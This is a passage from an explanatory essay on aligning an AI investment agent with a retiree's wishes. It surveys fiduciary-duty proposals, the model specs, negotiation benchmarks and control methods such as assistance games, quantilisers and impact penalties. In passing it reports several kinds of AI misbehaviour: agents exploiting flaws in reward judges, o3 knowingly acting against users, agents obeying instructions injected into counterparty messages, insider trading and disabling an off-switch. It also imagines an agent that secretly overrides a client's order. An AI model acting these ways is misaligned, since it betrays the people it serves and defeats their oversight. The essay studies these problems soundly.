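He argues that MIRI also expected difficulty with something between understanding and caring. It thought it would be hard to produce an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person can, in a form that others can inspect and use. His evidence includes a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI discussed the film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a picture of AI. Yet GPT-4 usually gives a sensible answer when you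 ask whether an outcome is good, and it generally does what you intended instead of what you literally said.

If Barnett is right, H's designers have an option that earlier researchers lacked. They can describe an outcome to a language model, ask whether the client would be content with it, and use the answer as the score, without having to write her utility function. A decent model would give a low score to a fortune she can't sell, and certainly to a plane crash.

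In a note added to his essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky answered that the essay was never about what an AI could predict or understand. The complexity of human values matters to his larger argument because someone would have to get an AI to want something that complex. In the debate over Barnett's post, he compared progress in prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if anyone knew how to build the rest. One reviewer of the post found it implausible to deny that the essay is a parable about AI. Barnett thinks the current arguments matter far more than who was mistaken ten years ago.

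Another critic objected that a program could just as well dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what was good. That program is short too, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model's knowledge can be part of the agent. This is a fair reply about convenience, but it doesn't explain how to make the agent act on the knowledge.

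Using the model's judgement as a score is also risky because an agent searching for high scores can find the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one ruinous plan in a thousand. If a designer tests it on ten ruinous plans, it has a 99% chance of rejecting them all. But an agent that searches through a million ruinous plans for high scores will find about a thousand that the judge approves. Barnett asks only that the function be about as good as human judgement, which is enough for answering questions but may not be enough for an agent to optimise hard. Agents trained against learned reward models have already had this problem.

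Barnett later wrote that around 2015, many people expected developers to give an AI a fixed goal, which it would then follow rigidly to some extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. He seems to be right about H's opening request, since models that advise savers suggest fairly ordinary portfolios. But some models have knowingly done what the user did not want, as o3 did on its research tasks. That behaviour fits Bostrom's account much better than the idea of a genie that misreads a wish.

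### What does "what she wanted" mean?

Even if the designers solve the problem of motivation, so that FAI does aim at what H wants, they still have to say what that is. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, separated six possible answers in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), and they can lead to different portfolios. In the table, H has told the agent to maximise her chance of reaching $1 million, and it must choose between the steady mix of 60% stock and the all-or-nothing gamble.

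| The agent follows her | Meaning | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she told it to do | The gamble |
| Intentions | What she meant by the instruction | The steady mix |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | The steady mix if she has always saved cautiously |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and well informed | Depends on what else she has |
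| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | The steady mix, unless nearly enough is no use to her |
| Values | What is morally right, as she or society defines it | Often either, if only she bears the risk |

Revealed preferences are a poor guide here because H retires only once. She may have bought both insurance and lottery tickets in the past, or kept the default fund her employer chose. An agent could infer little from these choices about whether she would accept a one in seven chance of ruin at 65.

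Informed preferences sound like the safest answer, but they don't always favour the safer portfolio. Say H has other resources worth B dollars, such as a pension, and values her total wealth by Bernoulli's logarithm (ln):

average utility of the gamble = 0.858 · ln(B + 1,000,000) + 0.142 · ln(B)

When B is zero, she rejects the gamble at any odds short of certainty, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Once B passes roughly $275,000, she prefers the gamble to the steady mix. Withdrawing 4% of that sum a year would give her an income of only $11,000. A more cautious saver, whose aversion to risk is 2, switches to the gamble at about $940,000. Nay's client needs her savings for necessities, so B is presumably small and the mix is right for her. An agent trying to learn her informed preferences should probably ask about her pension before asking about her tolerance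 for risk.

The plane crash shows how the last row of the table differs from the others. The crash would horrify nearly every client, so an agent that followed H's intentions would not cause it. But a ruthless client might not object, and then only a standard that takes other people into account reliably rules it out. Gabriel favours principles that combine the six standards rather than any one of them, and thinks the main difficulty is finding principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair.

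### A client who wants the gamble

Suppose H has a modest pension and wants to buy the house her family has rented for thirty years. It will cost $1 million, so $900,000 would not be enough. She has studied the possible outcomes, knows she could lose everything, and still asks for the all-or-nothing policy.

Her instructions, intentions and informed preferences now agree. The only possible objection is that they go against her interests, and even that is doubtful, since she may know better than FAI what the house is worth to her. John Stuart Mill discussed a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859). A bystander may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. But if he knows the bridge is dangerous, and falling is not certain, he should be left to decide whether to cross.

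By that standard, FAI should make sure H knows what she is choosing, including how far her chance of success depends on an assumption about the stock. FAI might ask again a week later, in case she answered in an unusual mood. It could also suggest buying the payoff as a contract, so that a sudden crash would not leave her in debt to lenders who never agreed to join her gamble. If she still wants to gamble, refusing would be hard to justify. Her family may suffer if she fails, but that is true of many choices people are free to make.

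### An agent that knows better

An agent that has learned not to take instructions too literally could easily become paternalistic, which means interfering with someone's choice for her own good.

Suppose H tells FAI to put all her savings in a stock fund. FAI predicts that she will panic in a crash and regret it, so it keeps 40% in the safe account without telling her. This lowers her median wealth. FAI may be right about the panic, but H never learns that she had a choice to make, and if she had already allowed for her nerves, FAI has corrected for them a second time.

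Overriding her also removes a safeguard. The agent may be wrong about what she really wants, and a clear order is her simplest way to correct it. If the agent may set aside clear orders whenever it predicts regret, it can treat her correction as just more evidence to interpret. She also couldn't tell a caring agent that ignored her from one pursuing its own goal.

Asking her is usually better than guessing, but it takes her time, and a client who has to approve every trade gains little from having an agent. FAI should save its questions for decisions that are large or hard to reverse, and on which reasonable clients differ. Accepting a one in seven chance of ruin meets all three criteria, so FAI should ask first, but it can choose between two similar index funds on its own.

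### What developers tell their models

Developers now address both faults in writing. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the published document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand human intentions and values as well as specific instructions. The first of the new version's five core values is faithfulness to human intent.

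*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the updated spec with the previous version and quotes its treatment of the two faults. OpenAI writes that a model that only follows instructions literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed", in cases that people did not fully anticipate. But it says a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model should consider how a user might respond if they had relevant information or more time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

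Under these rules, FAI would tell H about the risk of ruin, offer her something safer and carry out her decision. That seems right for both the client who had not thought about ruin and the one who wants the house. But Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations already settle the answer, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A client who confirms the gamble and then sounds frightened three days later would be a more useful example.

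Earlier versions of the Spec also dealt with misunderstanding. OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop", and told the model to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. The 2026 version now lets users explicitly override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects, which matters for harm to others. Mowshowitz regrets this change, although minimising harm remains one of the five values. Another rule requires the model to treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a simulation. A vending machine agent that followed it could not justify failing to pay a refund by saying the customer wasn't real.

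Anthropic takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it intends for its models. It wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should also consider the aims behind a request. A programmer who asks it to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices. By the same reasoning, when H asks an agent to adjust her stock funds, it should warn her if she couldn't sell the rest of her holdings.

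According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic's earlier constitution relied more on explicit principles and guardrails than on judgement in each situation. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, told Axios that people like others "looking out for us without being paternalistic".

These documents are also instructions, and a model could understand every sentence in them and still pursue something else. OpenAI acknowledges part of the difficulty by telling models to interpret the Spec as carefully as a user's request. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec either, and that the company is looking for training methods to make models act on its principles.

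## Can a fiduciary instruction or a more cautious agent close the gap?

A fiduciary instruction could rule out most of H's bad outcomes if the agent can identify what the duty requires and acts on it. There is some evidence that language models can identify what it requires, but much less that they act on it. A more cautious agent, which asks questions, treats its stated goal as uncertain or limits its own effects, could avoid some harms that nobody foresaw. But each of these cautious designs needs something that H's designers would find hard to supply.

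### What the extra words add

The third client in the story asks her agent to serve as a fiduciary as well as to reach a comfortable minimum. According to Nay, the fiduciary instruction points the agent to hundreds of thousands of past actions that courts have judged. H doesn't have to think of unsellable shares or last-minute borrowing, because judges have long decided what trustees and advisers may do with other people's savings.

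The underlying idea comes from the economics of contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) compares a badly specified reward with a contract that doesn't cover every situation. Contracts between people are always incomplete, since nobody can foresee everything and writing it all down would cost too much. They work anyway because law and custom supply the missing terms. If an employer tells a worker to carry boxes across a room as fast as possible and a vase stands in the way, the worker walks around it without being told to. He can predict how other people, and ultimately a court, would judge him for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for speed has no reason to make that prediction.

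Nay treats H's instruction as an informal contract of this kind, and the fiduciary duty as the term that fills its gaps. He relies on the legal distinction between rules and standards. "Do not invest in that company" is a rule, and "invest as a fiduciary to me" is a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules usually take more effort to write, because someone has to work out the answers in advance, while standards take more effort to apply, because people have to guess how a court will decide. Nay thinks AI reverses this. Teaching a model a standard takes more effort than giving it a rule, but the standard is then easier to use, because the model can apply it in situations that nobody listed.

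That may be right for routine questions, but it overlooks that a human standard keeps its meaning because a court can rule on each new dispute. Nay says an AI agent doesn't need those rulings because it learns what the standard means from past cases. In a new kind of market, FAI would then be applying its own guess, perhaps thousands of times, before a judge considered any of its trades.

He also argues that courts could supervise an agent far cleverer than any judge, because they already settle disputes about medicine and engineering without being experts in either. But those cases depend on records, expert witnesses and an injured person who notices the harm and sues, and the second client had nothing to sue over until she tried to sell.

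### What US law would forbid

Nay doesn't check the law against each of H's failures. The best place to start such a check is the prudent investor rule, which most US states have adopted through the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994. The rule governs trustees, but Nay expects an agent as capable as FAI to resemble a trustee more than a company that runs an index fund.

Under the act, a trustee must use reasonable care, skill and caution, and must choose a level of risk that suits the trust. She must diversify unless special circumstances make that unwise. She must also consider factors such as inflation, the beneficiary's other resources, and the need for liquidity, regular income and preservation of capital. Because each investment is judged as part of the whole portfolio, the act doesn't ban any type of asset.

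Investment advisers owe their clients duties of care and loyalty under US federal law. In a 2019 interpretation, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained that care includes forming a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives, advising in her best interest and monitoring her investments. Loyalty means not putting the adviser's interests ahead of hers, and disclosing conflicts fully enough for her to give informed consent.

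| What the agent does to H | Most relevant duty | Probable effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows without limit to raise expected wealth | Caution, suitable risk | Forbids it |
| Gambles everything on reaching $1 million | Caution, suitable risk | Forbids it unless H understands and wants it |
| Buys holdings she can't sell | Liquidity, diversification | Forbids it |
| Ignores how much income the money will buy | Regular income, inflation | Requires a plan, but can't guarantee the income |
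| Sells all her stock years before she retires | Inflation, total return | Requires a good reason |
| Prefers funds that profit its developer | Loyalty | Requires disclosure and consent, at least |
| Causes a plane crash | Criminal law | Forbids it |

The fiduciary duty deals best with the second client's problem. A trustee must consider liquidity, and putting a retiree's savings into one thinly traded company also breaches the duty to diversify. The duty to diversify does much less to prevent leverage. The single stock in H's market represents the whole market, so a portfolio with ten times her savings in it is already diversified. Only the requirements of caution and suitability count against the borrowing.

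The all-or-nothing gamble is a harder case, because H's instruction still tells the agent to maximise the probability of a minimum sum. Taken literally, that goal calls for the gamble, which conflicts with the duty of prudence added after it. Nay doesn't say which should take priority. The 1994 act lets the person who sets up a trust change or remove the prudent investor rule, so an agent could conceivably read the goal as an exception to the duty. A good human trustee would surely use the duty to interpret the goal instead. She would also ask about other resources, because a large enough pension can make the gamble reasonable.

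Fiduciary duty would not protect the passengers in the plane crash, because a fiduciary's loyalty is to the client. The 1994 act, for example, requires trustees to invest solely in the interest of the beneficiaries. Nay expects legal standards to reduce harm to outsiders because democratic law reflects the wishes of many people besides H. That is true of law as a whole, including the criminal law, which does protect the passengers. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) accordingly suggests training agents to be loyal except when an action would break the law. In the milder case, where the agent sells overpriced shares to other savers before the price falls, loyalty to H gives it a reason to go ahead, and the buyers have to rely on the rules against fraud and market manipulation.

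For these reasons, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on building law into AI systems, describes compliance with law as necessary but not sufficient. Many harmful things are legal, and breaking a law is occasionally the right thing to do.

Even a perfect fiduciary could leave H poor. Under the 1994 act, prudence depends on what the trustee knew at the time of the decision, so a trustee breaches no duty if a sensible portfolio halves in a crash. Very different portfolios could also meet the standard for the same client, such as a steady mix with 60% in stock and one entirely in a stock fund, so H would still have to say how much risk she wants.

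### Nay's test

To test whether language models understand fiduciary duty, Nay collected more than 18,000 US court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of that duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, one of the best language models at the time, then turned each opinion into a series of steps. Each step described the situation, what the alleged fiduciary did, and whether the court's view of it was positive, negative or uncertain. After the model removed the opinions for which its confidence was low, just over 500 remained, with a median of seven steps each.

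Nay then showed three OpenAI models the situation and the action, and asked them to predict the court's view. Curie, a smaller model from 2020, was right 27% of the time, text-davinci-002 73% and text-davinci-003 78%. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%. Curie may have scored lower than that partly because a model could also answer "unsure", which never counted as correct. When text-davinci-003 reported a confidence above 50 out of 100, its accuracy rose to 81%.

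The main weakness is that the best-scoring model had also written the labels. If it misread an opinion while labeling, it could easily misread the same facts the same way during the test, and the mistake would count as a right answer. Nay describes the results as provisional and planned to have paralegals check the data.

The one case that Nay prints in full, about a bank's retirement plan for its employees, suggests two more problems. First, the descriptions can give away the answer. One action is that the bank "failed to monitor the Plan's investments", and a model could guess how a court views that with little understanding of fiduciary law. Second, several steps begin with what the plaintiffs allege but carry a label for what the court thought. Courts often rule on whether a lawsuit may go ahead, and when they do, they assume that the allegations are true. If this was such a ruling, the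 court had not yet decided that the bank did anything wrong.

Today's models would almost certainly score higher, but a better score wouldn't show whether a model would refrain from a trade it predicts a court would condemn, which is the more important question. Kolt and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems engaged in insider trading, though a capable model presumably knows that this is illegal. They also point out that most legal tests of AI measure how well it does legal work, and few measure whether it obeys the law.

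In the longer term, Nay proposes training agents on the courts' judgments, a method he calls reinforcement learning with legal feedback. This would address the gap between knowing and acting, because the agent would be rewarded for conduct that courts approve of. But predicted approval would be another proxy, and Nay says that every reward is one. Courts often judge prudence by how carefully someone reached a decision, so an agent optimized hard enough for their approval might learn to write a memo showing careful reasoning and still make the same reckless trade.

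### Do agents behave as fiduciaries when told to?

Researchers have since tested agents' conduct as well as their legal knowledge. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, negotiate for an invented person over things like refunds, medical bills and rent. The agent was told the worst deal its principal would accept, which deals it had to ask about first, and some private facts. The other side followed a fixed script that exploited anything the agent gave away, so the same slip always cost the same amount.

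An agent succeeded if it got the right outcome without breaching loyalty, exceeding its authority or revealing a confidence. The models succeeded in 6% to 75% of episodes, compared with 92% for a simple program that Liu wrote to follow the duties. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach. The models rarely accepted less than their principal's limit, but they often revealed it to the other side. In one case, an agent disputing a bill mentioned that its client would accept $145, and she got exactly that amount.

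Liu also tried a fiduciary prompt on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The prompt told the agent that it owed fiduciary duties and made it check loyalty, authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence before each action.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Faithful success | Agreement reached | Exceeded authority | Revealed a confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 30% | 59% | 12% | 54% |
| Fiduciary checklist | 30% | 55% | 8% | 49% |
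| Longer loyalty instructions from another benchmark | 23% | 26% | 3% | 35% |
| Code that blocks unauthorised deals | 33% | 54% | 2% | 57% |

The checklist made some breaches rarer but did not raise the overall success rate. It helped most against instructions that the other side hid in its messages. The agent followed these 20% of the time with the checklist and 57% without it, though the rate without it varied between 46% and 57% from run to run. The longer instructions prevented more breaches, but with them the agent reached less than half as many agreements. The blocking code, which is a rule in the lawyers' sense, worked very well on the one duty it could check mechanically. It did not protect confidentiality because it did not check the messages.

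Liu tested one small model in haggling games, not the leading commercial models, so the result is weak evidence about FAI. *Same Person, Different Advice* tested several of the leading models on a task closer to H's. With an ordinary prompt, changing only a client's answer about risk moved the recommended share of stock by an average of about 16 percentage points across seven models. When the researchers told the models that they must act in the client's best interest, the average was still about 16 points, perhaps because the instruction adds little to a model's existing tendency to help.

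A fiduciary instruction also can't supply facts the agent lacks. In *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026) simulated four invented clients of a wealth manager who delegates work to AI. When they left a client's future liabilities out of the instructions, faithfully optimising what remained produced portfolios that broke the client's liquidity requirements in two of eight decisions. They also compared instructions in ordinary professional prose with two more formal versions, running each once in 32 situations. All three versions led to the right decision every time, but each came with the same calculators, evidence checks and simulated approvals. The results suggest that complete information and outside checks matter at least as much as legal or mathematical wording.

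The law partly accounts for missing facts. Kurz and colleagues explain that under European Union rules, an adviser that lacks necessary information about a client may not make a recommendation. Swiss law requires such an adviser to warn the client that it can't assess whether the service suits her. An agent that took these duties seriously would ask H about her pension and debts before placing an order.

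### Whose agent is it?

FAI also has a developer, which can give it instructions that H never sees. *AI Agents and the Law* describes a shopping agent whose platform has told it to favour certain sellers even when others are cheaper. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that the customer may still pay less than her maximum, in which case the agent has helped her without being loyal to her.

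A retirement agent could do the same for decades. Suppose a fund company runs FAI and has it choose the company's own stock fund, which costs 0.5 percentage points a year more than an identical fund elsewhere. If H keeps all her savings in stock, her median balance after ten years falls from $802,000 to about $763,000. Her portfolio looks prudent, and she may never learn that the higher fee cost her about $39,000.

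Sometimes the conflict of interest is openly part of the system's goal. Kurz and colleagues had their system maximise a weighted combination of the client's and the manager's outcomes. With the weights they chose, it picked a higher tier of service than was best for the client in six of the eight decisions. Each of these choices cost the client the equivalent of €1,178 to €2,264 and gained the manager €3,062 to €10,381. The researchers argue that the manager's interests shape the service anyway, and that writing them down at least lets a reviewer see the trade-off.

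An AI agent may fail its user even if it has no interests of its own. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of agents that use confidential information for marketing or to train new models. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) therefore places the duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour on the developer, which controls how an assistant behaves and can change it at any time. He argues that these duties must be open-ended standards because the developer's discretion is so broad. A developer can breach them without harming anyone, for example by training an assistant to keep users engaged when that conflicts with the users' interests.

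This seems a necessary addition to Nay's proposal. A human fiduciary who betrays a client may have to repay the client's losses, hand over the profits and leave the profession. FAI owns nothing and isn't a legal person, so these penalties can't deter it. The threat of liability can deter only the people who build and run it. They would then have a reason to find out whether it behaves as a fiduciary before giving it H's savings.

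### An agent that asks first

Other remedies change how the agent treats its goal instead of adding a legal duty. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of these, the assistance game. The agent is rewarded for doing what the person really wants, but only she knows what that is, so the agent has to learn it from what she says and does. It can then earn reward by asking questions and accepting correction.

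A follow-up paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), analyses the simplest case. The agent can carry out a plan, drop it, or propose it to the person, who can then allow or stop it. Suppose the plan is the all-or-nothing gamble, and FAI doesn't know whether H wants it. If she does, the gamble is worth 10 more to her than the steady mix. If she doesn't, it is worth 20 less.

| FAI's confidence that H wants the gamble | Best result without asking | Asking, if H always answers correctly | Asking, if H answers wrongly one time in five |
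|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 (keeps the mix) | 3 | −0.4 |
| 90% | 7 (gambles) | 9 | 6.8 |
| 100% | 10 (gambles) | 10 | 8 |

When H's answers are reliable, asking is never worse than deciding alone, and strictly better whenever the agent has a real doubt. This is the approach's best theoretical result, because it gives the agent a reason to accept supervision without a separate rule requiring it. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues reported in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that an assistant trained this way helped people build houses in the video game *Minecraft* with fewer actions of their own, although it did not know at the start which of an enormous number of possible buildings they wanted.

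The incentive disappears in the last column, where FAI must follow H's answer and expects her to be wrong one time in five. It then prefers to decide for itself in all three rows. An agent that is certain gains nothing by asking, even if H is always right, and its certainty can be misplaced. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) cites Ryan Carey's 2018 finding that the approach depends on the agent starting with a correct description of the preferences people might have. If every goal that FAI considers possible counts quoted wealth, FAI can be wholly uncertain about H's tolerance for risk and still never ask whether she needs to sell.

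Asking helps when someone knows which question to ask. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, a clarifying question cut the average swing caused by a mistaken answer from 33.5 points to 1.9. Warning the models that such answers are unreliable cut the swing only to 17.8 points and also halved their response to changes the client intended. But the researchers wrote the clarifying question, and the client's replies were perfectly clear. FAI would have to notice for itself that a question was needed.

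### Treating the stated goal as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed another approach in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The agent treats the goal it receives as evidence of what its designers want, and it takes account of the situations they had in mind when they wrote it. Designers tend to choose a goal that produces good behaviour in those situations, so the goal is strong evidence of what they want there but very weak evidence of what they want in situations they hadn't thought of.

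Suppose FAI's designers told it to maximise H's account balance, and tested it only with widely traded funds. FAI considers two explanations for this goal, that H wants a high balance or that she wants money she can spend. In the tests, she could always spend every dollar of the balance, so the designers would have been equally likely to choose this goal in either case. Their choice therefore gives FAI no reason to favour one explanation, and if it started with even odds, the odds stay even.

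FAI then finds the 400,000 thinly traded shares, which would appear on a statement at $2 million but might sell for only $850,000. The alternative is an ordinary fund worth $1 million on either explanation. An agent that takes its goal literally buys the shares. FAI would buy them too if it were merely uncertain, because the average of $2 million and $850,000 is $1.425 million, more than the fund is worth. It also has to be averse to risk when the explanations give different values. If it judges each choice by the worse of the two, it compares $850,000 with $1 million and buys the fund.

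The 2017 paper combines both ingredients in the same way. In its main example, the designers of a robot that crosses a landscape had thought about grass and dirt but not about lava. A robot that literally followed the stated reward drove across the lava. The cautious robot went around it without being told that lava was dangerous, because the stated reward carried no information about lava.

The main objection is that the agent can only doubt its goal in ways it can represent. If FAI's data don't record how easily holdings sell, it can't tell the two explanations apart and sees no reason to be careful. Too much doubt is also a problem, because markets constantly produce conditions that were absent from the tests. An agent that always assumed the worst about anything new would leave H's money in the safe account, where it reaches only $611,000.

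### Limits on optimisation

A quantiliser limits how hard the agent searches. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016). The designers start with a set of ordinary actions, such as the retirement plans that human advisers recommend. The agent ranks these by how well they meet its goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, such as the best tenth, instead of always taking the best one.

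This comes with a guarantee that doesn't depend on knowing what could go wrong:

chance of a harmful outcome ≤ (its chance under ordinary actions) / q

If fewer than one in a billion advisers' plans would cause a plane crash, a quantiliser that chooses from the best tenth has less than one chance in 100 million of causing one. This bound holds even if the designers never specify plane crashes as a harm, and none of the other remedies offers such a simple bound on harms that nobody thought of. Like the theorem on limited capability, this result shows that some restraint can make a flawed goal safer.

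The bound gives much less protection when the harm is fairly common among ordinary actions. Suppose 2% of advisers' plans would ruin H, and these plans score best on the chance of reaching $1 million. A quantiliser using the best tenth would pick a ruinous plan 20% of the time, which is worse than the 14% risk of ruin in Browne's all-or-nothing policy. Lowering q limits the agent to higher-scoring plans and weakens the guarantee further.

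Repeated decisions also weaken it. If FAI picks from the best tenth every month for ten years, the bound on any particular sequence of actions grows tenfold each month, and after 120 months it is useless. FAI should therefore choose a ten-year plan once, but it would then need a large collection of complete plans to choose from, each specifying how an adviser would respond to every crash and boom. It would also give up most strategies that no human adviser would think of, which are presumably part of the reason for hiring an artificial one.

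### Penalties for side effects

The remaining approach lets the agent pursue its goal but charges it for changing other things. The difficulty is to measure change without listing everything that matters. Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of extra goals, which may be completely random, and penalise any action that alters how well it could achieve them. Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves the vase, so the penalty can discourage the breakage even though nobody mentioned vases. The agent maximises:

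stated reward − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / ΣQᵢ(nothing)

Here Qᵢ(action) is how well the agent could do on extra goal i after the action, and Qᵢ(nothing) is how well it could do if it did nothing at that moment. The designers choose λ, the strength of the penalty.

Turner and colleagues tried the method in five small grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner where nothing could retrieve it, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. The full version of the method, which planned ahead using a perfect model of each world, avoided all five side effects. It needed only a few random goals, and in one test five were enough. This supports the researchers' idea that protecting the ability to pursue many goals usually protects the ability to pursue the right one. That would be useful for H, since an agent that left its off-switch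 alone would presumably also let her close her account.

The grid worlds are tiny, however, and the method would penalize an investing agent for making H rich. The penalty counts increases in what the agent could do as well as decreases, because an agent that resists shutdown is increasing its options. But money also increases the agent's options, since it helps with almost every goal. A trade that improved FAI's prospects on every extra goal by 40% would be penalized as much as one that reduced them all by 40%. With the λ of 0.67 that Turner and colleagues used by default, the penalty would be 0.27 in either case, compared with a total reward of 1 for completing a task in most of their worlds.

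Doing nothing is also a poor baseline in a market. In the grid worlds, an agent that stands still rarely makes matters worse. But if FAI has borrowed heavily on H's behalf, the most dangerous thing it can do during a crash may be to stop trading, and this formula never penalizes it for doing nothing.
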